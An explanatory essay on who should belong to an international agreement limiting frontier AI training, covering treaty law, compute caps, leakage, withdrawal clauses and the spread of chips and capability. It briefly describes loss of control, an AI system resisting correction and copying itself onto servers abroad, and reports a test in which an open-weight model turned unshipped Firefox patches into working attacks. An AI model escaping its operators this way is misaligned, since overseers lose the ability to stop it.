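# Universal membership or democracies only: who must belong to an agreement on catastrophic AI risk

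## What do universality and democratic exclusivity mean for an AI agreement?

An international agreement on catastrophic AI risk would be a treaty or looser pact under which governments limit how companies and state laboratories build the most capable AI systems. None was in force in late 2026, and the people who want one disagree about who should belong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, by contrast, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

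*Universal membership* means that all or nearly all states are parties to the agreement. *Democratic exclusivity* means that only states that meet some test of democratic government can be members.

### A cap on training, and a state outside it

Suppose fifteen democracies agree that nobody on their territory will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. They do not invite a sixteenth state, an autocracy with money, engineers and a large stock of AI chips. A year later, a company there trains a model with nearly four times the limit. This does not violate the agreement, because the sixteenth state never joined it. The fifteen democracies have restricted their own companies without preventing the kind of model that worried them.

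The sixteenth state has not joined, so it is a *non-party* and the agreement does not bind it. *Leakage* is the part of an agreement's benefit that is lost because the restricted activity continues, grows or moves outside the agreement.

The cap itself needs some explaining. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of the kind computers do on decimal numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of them that go into training a model, which means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

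training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of one. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to pass each token through the model and four more to work out how each parameter should change. The model in the sixteenth state, with a trillion parameters and 60 trillion tokens of training text, therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × (6 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about right for a good 2023 chip at 40% of its peak), 100,000 chips would finish the training in a little over 100 days.

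Rule-writers like compute because they can estimate it before a training run starts, and because the largest runs need a very large building full of chips. The EU's AI Act already presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk". But compute is a stand-in for the capabilities people fear. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and that level changes. As training methods improve, developers get the same capability from less compute, so a cap that catches every frontier model this year may miss some in two years.

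AI systems run outside a coalition of democracies can still harm its members. Against Amodei's proposal, Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model's help threatens people whatever their government's alliances. An engineered pathogen would travel with its carriers. An attacker on any continent can launch a large cyberattack over a network connection. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer correct or stop, and a system with internet access might copy itself onto servers abroad.

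The likelihood of any of this remains disputed. When the UN's scientific panel on AI published its first findings, its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. His statement appears in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This lack of assurance applies to a model wherever its developer is based, though it is not a forecast of catastrophe.

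The company in the sixteenth state could also publish its model's parameters, making it an *open-weight model*. Anyone with the hardware, even in the fifteen democracies, could then run or alter it, including by training away its safety restrictions, and no government could recall the copies.

Catastrophic AI risk is thus, at least in part, a *weakest-link risk*, one whose overall level depends mainly on the least careful participant. Some invented numbers show how lopsided this gets. Say each of the fifteen runs a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the sixteenth state runs a 5% chance. If the sixteen chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.999¹⁵ × 0.95), or about 6.4%. If the fifteen halve their own risk, the total falls only to 5.7%. If the sixteenth state halves its risk, the total falls to about 4%. (A careless state with no frontier model,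 no chips and no prospect of either would barely change the sum. What counts is carelessness together with capability.)

### What the law lets the fifteen demand

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, protects the sixteenth state. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a "third state", meaning any state that is not a party, without that state's consent. For obligations, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to create the duty and that the third state expressly accept it in writing. The fifteen therefore cannot bind the sixteenth state by a unanimous vote or by treating its silence as consent.

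There are two limited ways around this. A treaty rule can become customary international law, which binds states in general, if enough states follow it in the belief that the law requires it. That usually takes years, and a state that objects persistently from the start can normally stay exempt. The UN Security Council can also issue orders that bind every UN member, because every member accepted that power when it joined. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such an order, and China and the United States lead in building frontier AI.

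Most large treaties bind a state only once it ratifies them by formally confirming its consent, often after a vote in its legislature. Until then, a state that has signed need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Counts of signatories can therefore make an agreement look stronger than it is.

The fifteen states can still refuse to sell chips to the sixteenth or shut its AI products out of their markets. These measures penalize it for staying outside the agreement, but they do not subject it to the cap.

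### Three meanings of "universal"

A call for a "universal" AI agreement might mean that every state should be a party, or only that every state able to train a frontier model should be, which is a far shorter list. It might also mean that every state able to train such a model should follow the rule in practice, whether or not it is a party. This last condition is called *universal coverage*.

A treaty can have many members and still cover little of the world's frontier AI development. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, said in an interview on allAfrica that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China. If the other 191 UN members joined a treaty without them, its membership would be nearly universal, but it would miss most of the activity it was meant to limit. A treaty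 between just the United States and China would cover most frontier development, at least until developers elsewhere caught up.

Even a treaty that all the right states have joined may fail to restrain them. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and went on running a vast secret weapons programme. The convention has no inspectors. Ryan recounts how talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. States also sometimes comply with treaties they have not joined. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, yet since 1983 its official policy has been to follow the convention's rules on navigation, which it regards as customary law.

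Coverage reduces the danger from a catastrophic risk, and membership is one way to get it. Ryan thinks membership is nearly necessary. He argues that inspectors need to see the places "where the risks actually sit", and that governments comply more readily with rules they helped to write. The inspection argument is the stronger one, because a treaty can commit only its parties to giving access. Even so, the Soviet case suggests that membership helps only if the treaty gives inspectors something to do. Ryan's second argument, about legitimacy, is plausible, but he gives no example of a state that behaved differently because it had helped draft the rules.

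### Conditions on government and conditions on conduct

An agreement that does not admit every state needs an entry test. Democratic exclusivity tests regime type, meaning whether a state holds free elections and has independent courts and an independent press. A *conduct condition* tests what a state does with AI, regardless of how it chooses its rulers. For instance, a government might have to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and let outside inspectors into its largest data centres.

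A state can pass a test of conduct and fail a test of democracy, or the other way around. An autocracy that reports its training runs and admits inspectors meets the first test but not the second, while a democracy whose companies secretly train above the cap meets only the second. Someone also has to decide which states count as democracies, and those decisions can be disputed. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates political systems, began classing India as an "electoral autocracy" in 2021, a label the Indian government rejected. A coalition with a strict democracy test might therefore have to exclude India, the world's most populous country, or acknowledge that it chooses members partly for their friendly relations.

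Where inspectors can observe a government's conduct directly, conduct is a more useful test than regime type. Regime type may still be a useful clue to conduct, because a free press and independent courts make a secret training run harder to hide. But a regime test gives a government outside the agreement little reason to change anything, since it is unlikely to hold free elections for the sake of an AI treaty. Under a conduct test, the same government could start reporting its training runs within months.

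One difficulty with conduct conditions is deciding what counts as good enough. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, recommends judging partners by whether their safeguards give equivalent protection rather than by whether their rules look alike. He draws on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including NATO, the African Union and the G20. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses human authorisation before officials use an AI-supported decision, while the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov counts both as ways to keep such decisions open to challenge. If his idea were extended to a training cap, a state that licensed private data centres and one that owned them outright could both pass, as long as no run above the cap went undetected. But the shared priorities he found, such as data protection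 and workforce adaptation, are very different from a limit that rivals would have strong reasons to evade.

Some designs combine the two tests. A *democratic core* is a group of democracies that accept deeper obligations among themselves than they ask of other states. *Universal minimum obligations* are a short list of duties meant to apply to every state. The core can write this list, but Article 34 still applies, so an outside state owes those duties only if it consents to them or if one of the two narrow ways to bind it without consent is available.

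### Who may join the arrangements that exist

No current international arrangement caps AI training, but several bring states together on AI, and their membership rules cover most of the range from open to closed.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025. The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, as Guterres explained at a United Nations press conference, so no states belong to it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political body and gives every government an equal seat, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Written submissions before its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, gave an early indication of how such wide membership affects priorities. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first,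 while most other groups put safety first.

The second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must convene it and hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". This step comes well before agreeing on any rules. The result will feed into a review, scheduled for September 2027, of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

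The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding convention on AI in May 2024. It is open to countries outside Europe, and 11 non-members, including the United States, helped to draft it, as TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported. A state that did not help to draft it can join only if it is invited with the agreement of all existing parties. The convention has no formal democracy test, but it obliges parties to protect democratic institutions from AI, which would fit poorly with one-party rule. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*, a Greek news report, lists the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada among the signatories. The European Parliament has backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, but the EU's member governments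 still had to give final approval after the vote, according to the Ukrainian legal site SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and a Chinese official said then that membership was open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the signatories, but also Brazil, so they are not all autocracies. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 or EU country signed.

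By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and described China as the first to ratify, according to a briefing reported in the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian trade site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so WAICO's legal start date remains unclear.

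The network of AI safety institutes is the most closed of the group. Government testing bodies launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. China was not a founding member, but Kenya and Singapore were, and neither would pass a strict democracy test.

| Arrangement | Who may join | Who is in, late 2026 | What members take on |
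| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | Individual experts, no states | 40 people | Reports on the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every UN member state | All 193 have a seat | Discussion, no binding duties |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Council members, the EU and states that helped draft it; others by invitation | Signatories include the EU, US, Japan, Canada and Israel | Binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, once a state ratifies |
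| Network of AI safety institutes | States the existing members accept | Founders: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Joint testing and research, no treaty |
| WAICO | Any willing government, as China described it in 2025 | 38 founding members; China and Russia have confirmed their consent | Cooperation and capacity-building |

Only the Global Dialogue has both the United States and China as participants, and it imposes no obligations on either. The Council of Europe convention imposes duties, but it excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national-security work, and mostly does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, which includes training runs. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development"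 of AI, with no mention of a limit on training. Judging by the public descriptions of all three, the sixteenth state could participate in the Dialogue, ratify the convention and join WAICO, and its 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would still probably break no rule.

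## How does leakage weaken an agreement that leaves states out?

The sixteenth state's training run is the clearest example of leakage, but an agreement can also lose its effect in other ways. Companies can move their work to a non-member state. Models and methods developed outside the agreement can spread to its members. Members may also abandon their own limits because an outsider is catching up.

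### Companies that move out

To train above the cap, a company in one of the fifteen democracies needs chips, electricity, engineers and a government that allows it. It could move the whole operation to a country outside the agreement, or stay where it is and rent a data centre in such a country, with its engineers logging in from home. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the cross-border problems of AI governance and calls it *regulatory arbitrage*, meaning that firms relocate to avoid stricter rules.

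AI companies warn of leakage. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has argued that regulatory arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight, and it told a British consultation on copyright that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models". A company that dislikes a rule has an obvious reason to exaggerate how easily it could leave. The paper disputes the arbitrage argument and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth.

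Firms that want to avoid an agreement's rules also have few places to go. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that most countries lack the chips, data centres and power to train or host a frontier model. Members can also write rules that apply to companies abroad. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers if they intend their system's output for use in the EU, and its preamble states that the aim is to prevent circumvention. Even so, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a firm could process copyrighted training material outside the EU, exploit the uncertain reach of EU copyright law, and still produce a model that affects the European market.

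*Beyond Training* (2026) runs into the same territorial limit when it considers how a government might regulate *inference*, the running of a model after training. The paper rates sixteen of twenty possible mechanisms as usable by a single jurisdiction, but none of its main mechanisms reaches a foreign provider that does not sell there, or a state that runs models on its own machines. A training cap would have the same weakness if it applied only to data centres on members' territory. Applying it to members' companies wherever they train would close much of the gap, though engineers could still resign and take jobs abroad.

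### Developers that were never inside

A non-party with its own AI industry does not need anyone to move there. The agreement may nevertheless change how fast that industry grows.

An agreement could speed up AI development in the states it leaves out. If members buy fewer chips for large training runs, outsiders may get chips more cheaply, unless the members restrict exports. An outsider could also take the lead once the leading states have stopped. It would still benefit from whatever safety the members' restraint provides, without contributing to it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe this as free-riding and expect it to leave total spending on safety too low. But they allow that a few powerful states may care enough about the result to pay for it whatever the others do.

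The agreement could also slow the outsider down, because followers learn from leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower whose monthly progress has two parts:

follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Gan's value for δ is about 0.106, so diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. Once the leader halts, it produces nothing new to copy, so the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap shrinks. In his main example, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a halted leader.

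Gan took both of those figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them. The fitted model implies that diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. The result also depends on the follower's resources. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. A pause by the members may therefore gain more time than their raw lead suggests, but much less against a well-equipped outsider.

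### What comes back across the border

Gan treats diffusion as running only from the leader to the follower, but knowledge can also travel from outsiders to members, most obviously through an open-weight model. A published training method may weaken a compute cap just as much. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach, above the fifteen democracies' limit of 10²⁶. If a laboratory in the sixteenth state then publishes a method that needs only a third of the compute, any company in the fifteen can reach the same capability without exceeding the limit.

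People in member states can also use outside models through online services. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that if governments severely restrict access to AI without offering a regulated alternative, people will use AI through unofficial channels, depend more on foreign cloud computing and switch to providers outside Western rules. These predictions concern limits on access, whereas a training cap limits what developers can make. But the effect could be similar if the best model available under the cap became clearly worse than one sold from outside the agreement. Customers in member states would then be helping to pay for the outside developer's next training run.

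Members could bar AI services from a state outside the agreement from their markets, as parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties. It would be much harder to police a model file that anyone can download and copy.

### When members give up their own limits

An outsider can undermine an agreement before it has trained a single dangerous model. It only has to look likely to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works through this possibility for a cap on training compute. He assumes that China and the NATO states sign, and that the remaining states have much less capacity to develop frontier AI, but not a negligible amount. (He thinks it likelier that every state able to host such development would end up signing. He picks the harder case to see whether the agreement can cope with it.)

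Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He has in mind a non-party that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a data centre to house them. When it finishes, it will be roughly level with the leading members, who will want to be free of the cap by then. But a treaty normally binds a departing state until a notice period ends. If that period is longer than the construction time, the non-party can start training while a departing member is still bound by the cap.

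Finke assumes that the cap is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, but one developer has finished a frontier facility in about four months. He therefore recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years.

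The four-month figure is based on a single construction record, and builders may get faster. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If they could track large chip purchases, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. After construction, the outsider would also have to train its model, which would take about another hundred days on the sixteenth state's 100,000 chips.

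Omitting the withdrawal clause might not keep every state in the agreement. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could be such a change. That reading seems generous, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and governments that negotiate a cap knowing who has stayed outside would struggle to claim they did not foresee this one.

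The United States once left a treaty because of states that never belonged to it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences in the United States and the Soviet Union. When George W. Bush took the United States out in 2002, he argued that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", both of which were threats from outside the treaty.

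Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if every capable state belonged to the agreement. A single capable outsider can therefore weaken the promises that members make to each other, even if it never builds the data centre, because any member can use the four-month exit, including one that already wanted to leave and needed an acceptable justification.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers an explanation for why governments might resume a race they had just agreed was dangerous. The winner keeps most of the prize, but everyone suffers the catastrophe. A state that expects its rival to go ahead will face the danger whether or not it holds back, so only the prize affects its decision. The paper identifies a "suicide region" in which actors rush to deploy a technology even though its expected value is negative. In this model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens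 the gap between what the racers do and what would be best for society.

The leakage argument is weaker against an outsider that is far behind, because the members can wait to see whether it goes ahead. It is also weaker if a second racer makes the catastrophe more likely, because a state that stays out of the race then still reduces the danger to itself.

### The leakage rate

Economists have studied a similar problem with carbon for decades. When some countries make emissions expensive, some of the emitting moves elsewhere. They measure the loss with the *leakage rate*:

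leakage rate = increase in emissions outside ÷ reduction in emissions inside

At a leakage rate of 25%, cutting emissions by 100 tonnes at home raises them by 25 tonnes abroad, for a net cut of 75. At 100% the policy does not reduce global emissions, and above that it increases them. The rate can also be negative, for example if cleaner technology spreads to countries outside the policy.

*The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) reports a comparison of several models of the world economy, organised by the Energy Modeling Forum. Each model simulated a coalition of developed countries cutting global emissions by 10%. Leakage ranged from 5% to 19%, with a mean of 12%. Some of it occurred because regulated factories lost business to unregulated ones. The rest occurred because the coalition burned less oil, gas and coal, which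 made these fuels cheaper for everyone else. A carbon charge on imports, with rebates for exporters, reduced the mean to 8%.

*Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) used past changes in energy prices instead and found an average leakage rate of 25%. Its estimates ran from about 7% for the United States to 46% for Switzerland, though the Swiss estimate was the only one that was not statistically significant. Small economies that trade a lot tended to have higher rates. The widest range comes from *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), which pooled 25 modelling studies with rates from −8% to 90% and a mean of 27%.

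Chen and colleagues also found that larger coalitions had less leakage. The leakage rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of world emissions under the policy. Which countries join can matter even more. In one of the studies they review, leakage through lost competitiveness dropped from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Research on firms' actual behavior finds that some moved investment away from the EU's carbon market and from China's pilot schemes, but the evidence on trade in goods is mixed.

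The pattern is useful for AI, because a cap on training would probably leak less if it included the countries to which companies could most easily move. The percentages do not carry over, since nobody has yet capped training and there is no leakage to measure. They also count only the *extra* emissions that a policy causes abroad, so a coalition of tiny emitters could have a leakage rate of zero and make almost no difference to the climate, because everyone else would emit as much as before.

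### When one careless participant is enough

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, so the harm depends on total emissions. Other dangers work differently. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which separate efforts can produce a shared benefit. Under the summation rule, the benefit depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends on the smallest contribution, as when each citizen of a low island builds a stretch of its sea wall. Under the best-shot rule, it depends only on the largest contribution.

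Barrett's book on global public goods, *Why Cooperate?*, has separate chapters on aggregate efforts and weakest links. A review of the book illustrates the difference by noting that the world can limit climate change, an aggregate effort, without help from Monaco and Montenegro because they emit so little, but can eradicate polio, a weakest-link problem, only if every country cooperates.

Hirshleifer concluded that people have less reason to shirk under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because nobody else can make up for a gap in the wall. This does not apply well to frontier AI, because a developer that ignores a training cap may gain money, military power or a lead over its rivals, while an islander who leaves a stretch of wall low gains little beyond the effort saved.

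Whether states should hold back also depends on how the risks combine. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes two players who can each press a button that sets off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Pressing it damages both players equally. If the two risks add together and the expected damage is high enough, each player does better by not pressing, whatever the other does. If the risks do not add together, a second press does no further harm, so once one player presses, the other has no reason to hold back. The same level of damage then produces a *stag hunt*, a game in which each player's best move is to copy the other. The essay suggests that the real situation is probably somewhere between these two cases.

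### Five developers, three members

A hypothetical example shows how much a partial agreement might still achieve. Five developers in five countries each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Three of the countries then sign an agreement that lowers their developers' annual risk to 0.2% each.

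The table gives the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe. The last column assumes the opposite extreme from independent failures, in which the developers share the same flaws and the most careful one fails only in years when all the others do. The total then equals the highest risk from any one developer.

| Situation | Each member | Each outsider | Total if independent | Total if failures coincide |
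| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Three join, outsiders carry on as before | 0.2% | 2% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Outsiders take more risk | 0.2% | 3% | 6.5% | 3% |
| Members then give up their limits | 2% | 3% | 11.4% | 3% |

If the risks are independent and the outsiders do not react, the agreement cuts the total risk by 5.1 percentage points. If each outsider's risk rises to 3%, perhaps because companies have moved there, the cut shrinks by 1.9 points. That is a leakage rate of about 38%, higher than most of the averages for carbon, but the world is still safer than it was without the agreement. The agreement raises the total risk only if each outsider's risk passes about 4.6%, more than double its starting level.

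Partial membership can therefore be worth having, but the largest remaining risk is still outside the agreement, as with the sixteenth state. Making the members perfectly safe would cut the total risk only from 4.5% to 4.0%, while persuading one outsider to join and match the members' 0.2% would cut it to 2.8%.

In the last column, where failures coincide, the three members' efforts do not reduce the overall risk, and any increase in risk outside makes the agreement harmful. Real AI risks are unlikely to fall at either extreme. Developers use similar methods and read the same research, which makes their failures more likely to coincide. But a terrorist's misuse of one company's model need not coincide with an accident at another.

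The example also leaves out what happens if outsiders take the lead. It assigns each developer a fixed risk, but a more capable model may be more dangerous, and the members' restraint may determine who builds it first. In Gan's simulations, two rules that slowed only the leader, one of them a monthly ceiling on risk, lowered the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one. Both rules delayed the leader late in the period, when models were already very capable and the follower could catch up. Gan describes his inputs as illustrative, so the simulations show that a one-sided limit can backfire, but not how likely that is. An outsider with few chips would struggle to get near the lead, even if its government did not restrict it.

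## Which states could train a frontier model outside an agreement?

Few states have enough chips to train a frontier model. As of late 2026, only the United States and China have developers that train models at or near the frontier. More states could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, because that takes much less hardware than keeping up with the leading developers.

### What each membership rule would cover

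*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. Epoch added up the performance of the large AI chip clusters it knew about in May 2025.

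Those clusters were only part of the total. The memo's chart shows about 1.4 million *H100-equivalents*, a unit that expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Part of the gap reflects growth, since the Stanford figure is more recent and capacity has been more than tripling every year, but the shares still come from a sample.

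Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips went. Its October 2026 figures show that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier count that gave China 15% measured something different, so the lower figure does not show that China lost ground. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured in electrical power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at an eighth, including compute that Chinese users access remotely through the cloud.

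The table shows the combined share for each of four possible memberships. The last column uses Europe 2031's assumptions for 2031, with Europe in place of the EU.

| Members | Shares of May 2025 | Shares of October 2026 | Assumed for 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and EU | 80% | No EU figure | 74% |
| US and China | 90% | 82% | 84% |
| US, China and EU | 95% | No EU figure | 89% |
| Every state except China | 85% | 90% | 85% |

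On the 2025 shares of compute, a pact between the United States and China would cover ten points more than one between the United States and the EU. On the newer shares, a pact between the United States and China would cover 82%, and an agreement of every state except China would cover 90%. The agreement without China could still leave more danger outside, because China's 10% supports several frontier developers. The 18% outside the United States and China is spread over many governments, and perhaps none of them has enough in one place to support a frontier developer.

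Training is more concentrated than hardware. Poleg charted the models in Epoch's database by country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

The answer also depends on whether an agreement counts chips by location or by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies run data centres in many countries, so if the United States joined and applied the cap to its companies everywhere, the agreement would cover some chips in states that had stayed out.

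### Crossing the cap and reaching the frontier

The sixteenth state used 100,000 chips for its training run of 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, about 29,000 chips would reach the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues, so it could reach the cap in about four months if it were used for nothing else. The EU plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips.

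Governments and companies elsewhere are planning on a larger scale. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned sites includes 1 gigawatt in India, 3 in South Korea, 1.5 in Saudi Arabia and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch expected the Indian site to hold about 450,000 chips. It calls many of these estimates very rough, and some of the sites may never open. But Europe 2031 also expects the rest of the world to have more AI computing power than Europe by 2031, even if the largest projects elsewhere run a higher risk of failure.

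Staying at the frontier costs far more than crossing the cap once. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, on a cluster worth $20.6 billion. They think no mid-sized economy could sustain that alone without something like a wartime budget. Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral AI, was behind the frontier in May 2025. Mistral Medium 3, which it released that month, scored 135 in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored 147.

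According to the memo, such countries could build competitive models together by pooling chips, data and researchers. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who were born elsewhere but now work for American companies, and they may not want to go home. The memo argues for a joint project, which creates an incentive to be pessimistic about going alone and optimistic about pooling.

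A democracies-only agreement and a US-China agreement would leave out very different states. If only democracies can join, China is the main outsider now, and the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia could be next. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and operate it with American companies, which would give Washington some leverage over the campus. If only the United States and China join, most of the capable outsiders are democracies, including the EU's members, Japan, South Korea and India. The joint project that Abecassis and colleagues propose could then itself be a source of leakage.

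### How far the followers trail

Chinese developers have built more capable models than their share of chips would suggest. Epoch compares models by combining the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A lag of seven months means a follower now scores what the leader scored seven months ago.

| Comparison | Measure | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models behind American | Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
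| Open-weight models behind closed | Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed | Epoch's index of cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |

Epoch AI notes that every model at the top of the general index since 2023 has been American. But it also found that open models lagged by four months, and the best open-weight models of early 2026 came mostly from China. This suggests that China's lag had shrunk to about four months, at least on this index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 152, between two American models from the previous November, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (150) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153).

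Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. If the followers do this more than the leaders, they would look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would be closer to eight. Private tests can err in the other direction, according to the paper, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

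Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, reopened the dispute in July 2026. In Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A company chooses which tests to publish, so this is weak evidence that the gap had closed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Moonshot does not control, ranked Kimi K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind the same two models.

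A model can be months behind the leaders and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best score on the cyber index, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, a developer seven months behind the leaders reaches that level seven months after they do.

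### Why most states cannot simply build the chips

An outsider that wants to catch up needs hardware that only a few companies make. Nvidia designs chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling.

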